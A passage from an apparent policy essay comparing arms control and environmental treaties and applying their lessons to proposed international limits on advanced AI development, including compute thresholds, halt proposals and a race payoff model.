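The withdrawals strengthen the realist explanation for the ban. Several governments that had promised in peacetime never to use mines changed their minds once they could imagine needing them. Any ban made in peacetime has the same weakness, because governments give up the least by joining when the risk of war is low. But threat alone does not determine what governments do. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, and Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict. The treaty has also left the countries that withdrew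 with few mines and no factories to make them, so rearming will take years.

### Cluster munitions, small arms and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions were the closest match to landmines. They open in the air and scatter small bombs, called submunitions, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. In November 2006 the members of the 1980 convention could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, fifteen months after the first meeting. It exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which can find a single target and self-destruct. This exemption made it easier for countries that owned such weapons to join.

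| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty adopted | 1997 | 2008 | 2017 |
| Parties | 162 | About 110 | More than 70 |
| Stocks destroyed by parties | More than 55 million mines | Nearly 1.5 million munitions, holding about 179 million submunitions | None |
| Important holders outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India | All nine nuclear-armed states |

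In 2011 the United States and others tried to pass a weaker agreement on cluster munitions in the consensus forum. About 50 countries, many of them supporters of the ban, refused because they feared it would make the weapons acceptable again. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined the ban, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying some to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, a few months before it gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty.

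The attempt to control small arms, such as rifles and pistols, went much worse. A new network of organisations, modelled on the landmine campaign, formed in 1999. Activists had already drafted a convention on small arms during the landmine signing ceremony in Ottawa. But the UN conference they had hoped for, held in New York in July 2001, produced only a non-binding programme of action.

Brem and Rutherford, writing just before that conference, explained why the landmine model fitted small arms badly. Police and soldiers everywhere carry guns, so campaigners could not demand a complete ban. They had to ask instead for many measures on marking, exports, stockpiles and trafficking, and different organisations cared about different ones. Their opponents included arms exporters and gun lobbies as well as the major powers. At the conference, the United States refused to accept limits on civilian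 ownership or on supplying armed groups.

Campaigners did better when they narrowed their aim to exports. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires governments to refuse arms sales in certain cases, such as when they know the weapons would be used for genocide. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it under a consensus rule, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia did not join.

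The campaign against nuclear weapons copied the landmine campaign's emphasis on victims. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, worked with governments that held conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. The General Assembly then set up negotiations without a consensus rule, and in July 2017 delegates adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. It took effect in January 2021.

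No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Countries that gave up landmines often had stocks to destroy, but every party to the nuclear ban already had no nuclear weapons when it joined, and most had promised under an earlier treaty not to acquire them. Supporters expect the ban to work slowly, by making the weapons less legitimate and discouraging banks from financing the companies that build them. Some pension funds and banks have changed their policies, but no government has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty.

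### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign she coordinated, also helped to start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. It opposes weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. These do not include drones whose operators choose each target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who launches a weapon that selects its own targets may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

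Members of the 1980 convention have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. Their 2021 review conference failed to agree on new rules, and Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that had doubts. Newstes.ru (2021), a Russian news site, quoted a campaigner who expected countries such as Austria or New Zealand to start talks outside the UN. Five years later, those countries were still working within the convention.

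In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* describes this as a deadline for starting negotiations. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said Guterres had wanted them finished by then, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, after government experts had agreed in September on elements for a possible agreement. The experts favoured banning weapons entirely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Campaigners complained that the text left out requirements for weapons to be predictable and reliable. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups asked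 for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the same. The United States wanted five years, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*.

Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled and kept delegates from reviewing how well the convention's existing rules were working. Shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the delegates settled on a compromise that gives experts two years to "elaborate by consensus" an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

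More than 100 countries wanted new law, but Russia and several other countries were obstacles. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, drawing on *The Guardian*, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. The German foreign ministry, however, said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but could accept something else.

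### Would leaving the consensus forum help?

Some observers and former military officials now say that governments should prepare for talks outside the convention, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). One argument for leaving is speed. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in Geneva that governments can agree on a treaty in fifteen months (RBC-Ukraine, 2026), which is how long the cluster munitions talks took. Supporters can also point to October, when 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations.

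The consensus forum has a poor record. It has not banned a type of weapon since 1995, when governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people. It did adopt a protocol on clearing unexploded ammunition in 2003, although Antena 3 reports that it has adopted no new weapons law in 30 years. Hardly any army had blinding lasers in service, so governments gave up little by agreeing to the ban. Agreement on autonomous weapons would have been easier at a similar stage, before armies had begun to rely on them.

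The United States, Russia and Israel probably wouldn't join a treaty made elsewhere. All three oppose binding rules and are among the main developers. The landmine treaty worked without the largest powers partly because dozens of its members had mines to destroy. If most members of a treaty on autonomous weapons had no such weapons, it would be more like the nuclear ban. Ukraine and China, both large makers of drones, told the conference that they supported or could accept a new protocol. Their membership would make a treaty more useful, but China has previously described the weapons it wants to ban so narrowly that few real systems would count.

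Violators would also be harder to catch. Local charities can photograph a mine in the ground as evidence, but an autonomous drone may look the same as one that an operator controls and differ only in a software setting. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. Campaigners therefore could not simply repeat the kind of reporting that made the *Landmine Monitor* effective.

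Leaving the consensus forum would still have some value. A treaty could stop its members from buying these weapons and limit the number of armies that depend on them. The prospect of an outside treaty may also lead governments in the forum to accept stronger rules. Rutherford writes that governments strengthened the landmine protocol in 1996 once it became clear that campaigners had enough public support to push through a ban. But this pressure works only on governments that care about being left out, and Russia showed little sign of caring in Geneva.

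Supporters could start outside talks now or wait for the experts' recommendation in 2028. Waiting makes sense if the producers might accept binding limits, because even modest rules that covered them would restrain more weapons than a strict ban without them, but there is little evidence that they will accept any. Starting now would probably produce a treaty sooner, though the withdrawals from the landmine ban suggest that some members of the new treaty would leave if they decided they needed the weapons for self-defense.

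## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Campaigners won a ban on landmines without the United States, Russia or China, whereas the plan to control atomic energy failed because one great power would not accept it. Any single explanation for why treaties succeed has to account for contrasts like this. The last three columns of the table give the results on the three measures of success.

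| Case | Who campaigned | Cost of restraint | Substitute | Main producers | How others see a breach | Strongest states joined? | Text | Behaviour | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | American scientists | Very high | None | One country, then two | Inspectors on site | No | None | No change | Grew |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Scientists, peace and women's groups | Low | Underground tests | Three countries, later five | Debris, flashes and sound | Yes, except France and China | Binding | Members stopped | Fallout fell |
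| Tanker oil, 1973–78 | Bird and coastal groups, then the US government | Moderate | Cleaner equipment | Thousands of ships, few shipyards | Port inspections | Yes | Binding | Large change | Discharges fell steeply |
| Acid rain, 1979–94 | Scientists, Nordic governments, Canadian groups | Moderate | Scrubbers, natural gas | Power stations in many countries | Air monitoring and wind models | Some in 1985, more in 1994 | Vague, then specific | Disputed | Sulphur fell steeply, lakes recover slowly |
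| Nuclear accidents, 1986 | Hardly anyone | Very low | Not needed | Countries with reactors | Neighbours' radiation monitors | Yes | Binding | Little evidence | Unknown |
| Ozone, 1987 | Chemists, American environmental groups | Low | Partly ready | A few chemical companies | Air monitoring, trade records | Yes | Binding, later tightened | Large change | Chlorine is falling |
| Climate, 1992–2015 | Environmental groups, island states, students | High | Expensive at first, now cheap for electricity | Nearly everyone | National reports | Yes, but the United States is leaving | Binding targets for some, then self-chosen ones | Some change, hard to measure | Emissions are still growing |
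| Landmines, 1997 | Aid charities, veterans, survivors | Low in peacetime | Other weapons | More than 50 countries | Mines and victims on the ground | No | Binding | Members destroyed stocks, five left | Casualties fell, then rose |

Seven of the eight cases produced a treaty, so getting governments to sign one is an easy standard to meet. There is good evidence in only four cases (the test ban, tankers, ozone and landmines) that the treaty made its members do something they would otherwise have avoided. The cost column covers only what each treaty required. The 1963 test ban, for example, required little because it let governments go on testing underground.

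### Conditions and their exceptions

People who study these cases usually name some condition to explain why some treaties worked and others didn't. They may mean that the condition is necessary for a treaty to work, or that it is sufficient. One exception disproves either claim, though the condition may still help.

The degree of scientific agreement does not reliably predict how much a treaty will change its members' behaviour. By 2015 climate scientists agreed about the cause of global warming far more than American physicists had agreed about how to verify a test ban, yet the test ban changed its members' behaviour more than climate agreements did. Its negotiators had left out underground tests, which were the ones the physicists were arguing about. Governments also seem to respond more to evidence of their own losses than to firm agreement among experts. West Germany ignored solid evidence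 that acid rain was killing fish in Scandinavia, but acted when much weaker evidence suggested that it was damaging German forests.

A shocking event isn't enough to produce a treaty either. Hiroshima was the most shocking event in any of the eight cases, but no treaty followed. Governments agreed treaties on landmines and acid rain without any single disaster to prompt them. The record on nuclear accidents suggests that a shock mainly speeds up agreements that governments already find easy to accept.

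Substitutes make restraint cheaper, but governments can sign an agreement before they exist. DuPont had no finished replacement for its main refrigerant when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Nor does an available technology guarantee agreement, since Britain could have bought scrubbers for its power stations in 1985 and still refused to promise a 30 percent cut in sulphur.

Of the factors in the table, cost matches the outcomes with the fewest exceptions. The treaty that would have cost the most failed, and the next most expensive ended up with voluntary targets. Part of this pattern is hindsight, because observers tend to judge a treaty's cost by how readily governments accepted it. CFC producers fought regulation for a decade, and few would have called the cost "low" in 1980. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty are better evidence, because its terms stayed the same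 while the cost of keeping them rose, although Norway stayed in.

Having few producers helps only if governments can regulate them. Officials could regulate tankers and CFCs through a small number of shipyards and chemical companies, which had to obey the law wherever they operated. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy also depended on few parties, but these were two governments, and either could wreck the plan by refusing. By contrast, more than 50 countries had made landmines, and no single country's refusal could stop the others from banning them.

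Great-power support does not reliably predict a treaty's success, for a similar reason. The US Senate approved the 1992 climate convention unanimously, which was easy because the convention required no emissions cuts. A treaty needs the support of the states that cause most of the hazard, and these are not always the great powers, so the test ban could reduce fallout without France and China.

### A ban without inspectors

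Verification is harder to judge from the table, because in most of the eight cases outsiders could detect a breach without entering the country responsible. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, is a better test. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it on a huge scale. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes Biopreparat, a secret programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain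 in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992. The convention had 187 parties by 2024, so it looks like a great success if judged only by membership.

In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification methods. A later body, the Ad Hoc Group, drafted an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. (Wasil and colleagues attribute the draft to VEREX.) The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that a country could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried that inspectors would expose companies' trade secrets. More thorough inspections would have answered the objection about hidden facilities but made the problem of trade secrets worse. The Baruch Plan and the test ban talks had faced much the same difficulty.

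Since 1987 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports on their laboratories, and a support office with three staff helps manage them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a paper on how to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material, predicts that the parties would find it hard to reach consensus on new duties under the convention.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, but their account of chemical weapons shows its limits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, one member can demand an inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the other cannot refuse. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors could establish what had happened but could not make anyone act on it. The parties suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it with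 vetoes in the UN Security Council.

Verification therefore matters most when a government has a strong reason to cheat and can do so without leaving traces abroad. Biological weapons fit that description better than almost anything else, since the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon. But the Soviet Union probably would not have accepted inspectors in 1972. It had spent years resisting them in the test ban talks, so the realistic alternative to a treaty without inspectors may have been no treaty.

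### Penalties and shallow treaties

Members of the landmine ban destroyed their stocks even though the treaty has no penalties. Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's penalty by withdrawing. Payments brought China and India into the ozone treaty, but South Korea and Taiwan followed its rules without receiving any. On this evidence, neither penalties nor payments are always necessary, and a penalty does little if members can escape it.

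Whether a treaty needs penalties may depend on how much it requires of states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* against what they called the managerial school, scholars who had observed that states nearly always keep their treaties and that formal punishment is rare. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague rules, lack of money or skill, and economic upheaval, and recommended help and discussion instead of sanctions.

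Downs and colleagues replied that this record reflected a selection effect. They compared it to a school orchestra that stops rehearsing but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They called a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

A model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent shows why deeper agreements need stronger threats of punishment. If both agree to cut their tariffs by 5 percent, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to raise tariffs again for two periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to punish forever can support a cut of only about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5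 percent.

The table broadly fits this argument. The accident conventions and the Paris Agreement require little and have no penalties, while the tanker rules and the Montreal Protocol require more and have penalties. Downs and colleagues classed the Montreal Protocol as shallow, but that is true only of its early cuts. Its later cuts made it a deep treaty, and because it also has a trade ban, it supports their general point even better.

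Some cases are awkward for Downs and colleagues too. Around the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles and to cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that these treaties look deep, but suggest that the Soviet system had changed so much that the cuts may not have been a real sacrifice. If any deep treaty without penalties can be reclassified as shallow afterwards, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their theory. They also concede that new technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They concentrate on enforcement because policymakers know more about how to use it.

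The managerial school can cite Russia's missed deadline for CFCs as evidence. Russia missed it because its economy had collapsed, and the other parties responded with both help and pressure.

### Reviews of many treaties

Larger samples should give a better idea of how often treaties work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 of these studies reported enough detail to combine statistically, and they gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance generally achieved their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the review found no significant effect in the intended direction.

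*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, in a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, advises governments to be cautious about new treaties in fields other than trade and finance unless they include enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Among design features, only enforcement was associated with better results in those fields; procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not.

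There is little evidence for that advice. According to CTV News, two of the five environmental treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The finding about enforcement therefore rests on two treaties out of 33, and anything else those two had in common could explain it just as well. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but Mathieu Poirier, one of the reviewers, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these treaties worked with or without them.

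The overall result is an average over five environmental treaties, so we can learn little from it about any one of them. Nor does the lack of a significant effect show that there was none. To compare results as different as trade flows and child labour, the reviewers converted each one into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error. A tiny effect in a very large sample can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small sample. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* wrongly gives the number of agreements analysed as 250,000, which is a rough count of all the treaties in existence.

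In the review's favour, the researchers planned their comparisons by policy field and by enforcement before seeing the data. Their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists both.

Hoffman's team also found larger effects in studies that measured a treaty's impact from signing instead of from ratification or entry into force. Poirier suggests that the negotiations, with their publicity and contacts between officials, may have more effect than the law that follows. But the selection effect would produce the same pattern, because governments often sign when they have already begun to change. The studies of the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur had this problem.

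*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing two databases of environmental regimes, meaning treaties and the institutions around them. One database covers 14 regimes and the other 23, and both divide regimes into parts and periods to get more cases. Specialists judged what was achieved in each case and how much of it the regime had caused. In the larger database, states met or exceeded the requirements in 80 cases, and the specialists credited the regime with a large effect in 52 of them.

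In the smaller database, success depended heavily on the type of problem. When capable institutions dealt with a well-understood problem that did not set governments strongly against each other, the probability of a significant improvement in behaviour was 95 percent. It was about 11 percent when weak institutions faced a poorly understood problem with sharply conflicting interests. Conflicting interests alone were not decisive, but combined with uncertainty they made improvement much less likely. Uncertainty also destroyed cooperation in the laboratory experiment on climate thresholds.

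The disagreement between the two groups comes partly from their methods. Specialists who have spent years studying a treaty may give it too much credit, while statistical studies can miss a real effect when they cover few countries and emissions vary for many other reasons. *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt) reports that international environmental organisations that performed better between 2008 and 2018 also tended to have better ecological results, though some of them may have had easier problems.

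### What movements changed

Across the eight cases, campaigners were best at getting a problem onto the agenda, as they did with landmines. They could also increase the pressure to act, as when shoppers stopped buying spray cans or when American officials worried about how nuclear testing looked abroad.

Lawsuits worked where a court could enforce a duty the government already had, as with CFCs in the United States, but campaigners could not have used them against Stalin's government over atomic energy.

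Campaigners were also good at supplying data that governments lacked or preferred not to publish, as with the baby teeth from St. Louis and the calls to Chinese foam makers. This work can matter as much after a treaty as before it. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad and found that, four years after its adoption, most of the people interviewed in four rich countries saw no significant change in policy as a direct result. The researchers explained this using work by Steven Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen, who argue that agreements with social aims need incentives for governments, ways to promote compliance, and well-funded groups that press for implementation. Such a group pressed for implementation of the landmine treaty.

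Activist movements rarely changed a major power's view of its own security. Khrushchev probably accepted the limited test ban more because of the Cuban missile crisis and the quarrel with China than because of Western petitions. American restraint over landmines comes closest to an exception, but it weakened during the war in Ukraine.

Many campaigners believe they can overcome this obstacle by presenting their cause as a matter of security. *The Effects of Using Security Frames on Global Agenda Setting* (Duygulu Elcim, 2015), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, tested this idea on 38 international campaigns on health, the environment, human rights and humanitarian problems. It judged each campaign's success at three stages: getting attention, winning political commitments and having policies carried out. It then looked more closely at nine campaigns, including those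 on climate change, landmines and small arms, and at the campaign against diamonds that finance wars.

Duygulu Elcim found that presenting a problem as a matter of security worked no better than presenting it in other ways, and helped only when political conditions were already favourable. Campaigns often used several messages at once and aimed some of them at possible allies instead of governments. A security message could appeal to an audience because it left out concerns the audience wanted to avoid.

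These results do not show that a security message never helps. Campaigners may use one mainly when a cause is struggling, and a simple comparison would then hide any benefit. With only 38 campaigns, a few doubtful classifications could also affect the results.

Alliances between movements are another possible source of influence. In *Super-Networks Shaping International Agreements*, Schapper and Dee (2024) studied two coalitions that each joined separate networks of campaigners. One brought together groups from several fields to get human rights into the Paris Agreement, and the other campaigned for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In both, people with contacts in more than one network acted as brokers, and the members agreed on a single message to repeat to every government. Schapper and Dee argue that this made the campaigners harder to ignore and stopped them from competing for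 attention.

The study covers two cases chosen because the campaigners had succeeded, so it cannot show how often such alliances fail. Both successes were also limited to treaty wording. The Paris Agreement mentions human rights in its preamble, which creates no separate duty to protect them, and no country has dismantled a warhead because of the nuclear ban.

### What eight famous cases cannot prove

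The eight cases can disprove a rule, but they are much too few to establish one. A rule about treaties that fails one time in five would still have about a 17 percent chance of passing eight independent tests.

These tests are also not independent. The climate negotiators copied the sequence of the ozone treaties, and the American and Soviet officials who argued about inspections in 1958 already had the Baruch Plan as a precedent. If an early treaty succeeded partly by luck, later negotiators may have copied features that did not contribute to its success.

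The sample is also skewed toward famous cases. People remember great successes like the ozone treaty and great failures like the Baruch Plan, but forget treaties that worked moderately well. Hazards that were never negotiated over leave hardly any record. If many movements had good data and public support but never led to a conference, the table would make campaigning look more effective than it is.

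The date of the comparison also affects the results. In 1984 cooperation on acid rain would have looked like a failure, and in 2013, when casualties were near their lowest, the landmine ban would have looked like a lasting success. Comparing parts of a single case, as Mitchell did with the two kinds of tanker rule, avoids some of these problems but cannot show whether the same design would work on another hazard.

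## How the precedents apply to artificial intelligence

Many AI researchers fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, and then lose control of it. Some of these researchers want a treaty to limit the most advanced AI. Governments have never negotiated such limits, so supporters and opponents both argue from treaties on other hazards.

Advocates of international AI regulation most often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. In September 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the UN Security Council that the world must now regulate AI as it once had to regulate the atom, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban,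 cite infectious diseases as well as nuclear weapons. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that civil aviation is a better precedent, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI is already part of daily life.

Both supporters and critics of international AI agreements cite the Paris climate agreement. Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, calls for a similar framework that leading AI countries and poorer ones would both help to shape. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* treats Paris as a warning, because the United States promised to cut its emissions at once while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030. The pledges did differ in this way, but the agreement required neither country to meet its pledge, and the United States has left it twice.

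### What the nuclear comparison can show

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The review includes only works that made recommendations, so the sample favours people who already found the comparison useful.

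Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got around the secrecy of the American bomb programme, and concluded that rival AI developers would also stay close behind the leader. A company that put off its safety research until just before it built a very powerful system would then have little time to do it. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that sharing the more complex technologies took a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into a scheme in which no country would try to dominate the others with superintelligence, because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

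Critics object that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning. They add that anyone can copy software, and that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The bombing led to no treaty, however, which weakens the point about Hiroshima. Copying is a more serious problem, because nuclear inspectors work by accounting for material that nobody can duplicate.

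Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a good deal. It gives researchers terms for describing rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what is unlikely to work. Some precedents are more useful than others for this last purpose. Anyone who knows that software copies easily can see that nuclear-style accounting would not work on it, without studying the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Baruch Plan is more informative because its difficulties came from rivalry and the order of concessions, which would also be problems for an AI treaty. Hatz also cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. If they are right, the United States has little reason to accept limits on AI while it believes it is well ahead.

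### Three proposals

Most proposed treaties set a limit on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a company's chips perform to train a model. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and governments can count chips more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is. The European Union's AI law already imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

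*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Companies could train models above a computation threshold only under close oversight, and a network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if audits found the risk unacceptable. The proposal borrows its threshold from laws like the EU's and, like the Montreal Protocol, relies on experts who can tighten the rules. The treaty proposals reviewed in the paper set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Better algorithms let companies do more with the same computation, and some researchers would revise the limit every couple of months.

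The harder problem for a conditional treaty is deciding when its condition has been met. Ozone experts could measure chlorine, but Britain's AI safety institute has said that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. A model that cannot do the dangerous tasks in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do them may still be unable to do harm in practice. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would therefore require developers to show that a model is safe, as many regulators of dangerous industries do. This would only shift the problem to developers, who don't have reliable tests either.

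Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it above 10²². The ban is severe, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in early 2025, took about four times that limit. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, find existing chips and track new ones. Any group of more than 16 advanced chips (16 are worth about $500,000) would have to be kept in a monitored building.

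The limit on chips is consistent with the limits on training. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the monitored level and about two years to reach the banned one. The rule also works like the "red light" in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, because an unregistered group of 17 chips would break the treaty whatever its owner intended. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead and might expose secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They outline a staged approach, but the lead would still be hard to recover if the agreement collapsed halfway.

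The political scientist Robert Trager (2026), in a *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of development for now. Trager proposes a standards body instead, and cites the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as precedents. The closest model is the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, but does not inspect banks itself. Members must apply extra checks to transactions with a blacklisted country, and many banks stop doing business there. About 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

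Trager's AI body would likewise judge governments by their published laws, including whether those laws make companies report accidents and accept outside tests. Members could refuse to buy AI from countries that fell short, or to sell them what they need to produce it. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Trager thinks that governments could set up the body within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

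This penalty resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, and the body would ask less of governments at the start than either treaty would. But published laws reveal little about secret projects, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The task force also gets much of its power from banks' fear of losing access to dollars, which depends on American support. An AI body would have to influence the United States itself, which has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

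### How an agreement would end

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely, so someone would have to decide when scientists had reached that point. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier arms control and environmental agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone treaties. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover members that want to leave early, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

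Finke proposes five-year limits and a new organisation that would work out the conditions for relaxing them while they are in force. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, which began with research and added limits later. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end.

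The extension is the weak point because, if it needs everyone's consent, any government that wants to resume development can block it. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members might decide instead, but the United States and China would surely both insist on belonging to that group.

Members could also leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose this period because the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. Members could therefore respond if a country outside the agreement began one. The clause would also give the remaining members only four months' warning of a departure, less than the six months Russia's neighbours had to give before leaving the landmine treaty. Finke would drop the clause if every country able to build advanced AI had joined.

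### AI and the conditions for a treaty

Advanced AI has few producers, which makes regulation easier in one way. A small number of companies make the best chips and the machines that print them, so governments could control chips at a few factories, as they did with tankers and CFCs. But most of the computing power is in the United States and China, and either government could block an agreement by refusing it, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

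Copying weakens this control. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which lets anyone run the models. The best of these are only months behind the best closed models. None of the eight cases had an equivalent. A CFC factory stopped adding to the problem once it shut down, but published weights stay usable as long as someone has a copy. A treaty would therefore have to take effect before a company trained a dangerous model, and any delay would put more capable models outside its control.

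The gains from developing AI are large, as they were with atomic weapons and fossil fuels. President Donald Trump told the UN in September that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win overall, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that continued American leadership would do more for safety than treaties. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that a ban could lead to deaths, since an AI system that might help someone design a virus might also help produce a vaccine against it.

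No substitute for more advanced AI offers the same gains without the danger. Supporters of a halt would keep existing AI systems legal, and specialised tools might provide some of the medical benefits, but neither would give a government the military lead it hopes for. The 1963 test ban avoided this problem by allowing underground tests. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be similarly easy to accept, and it too would not restrict the main competition.

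The size of the risk is disputed, which matters more than in most of the earlier cases because it changes the kind of problem governments face. Suppose two governments can each choose to race to build superintelligence or to stop. Winning is worth 10 to a government and losing is worth −10, and each has an even chance of winning if both race. A catastrophe is worth −100 to each of them, and is equally likely whether one races or both do.

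| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Both stop | Race while the other stops | Stop while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0 | +8 | −12 | −2 |
| 20 percent | 0 | −10 | −30 | −20 |

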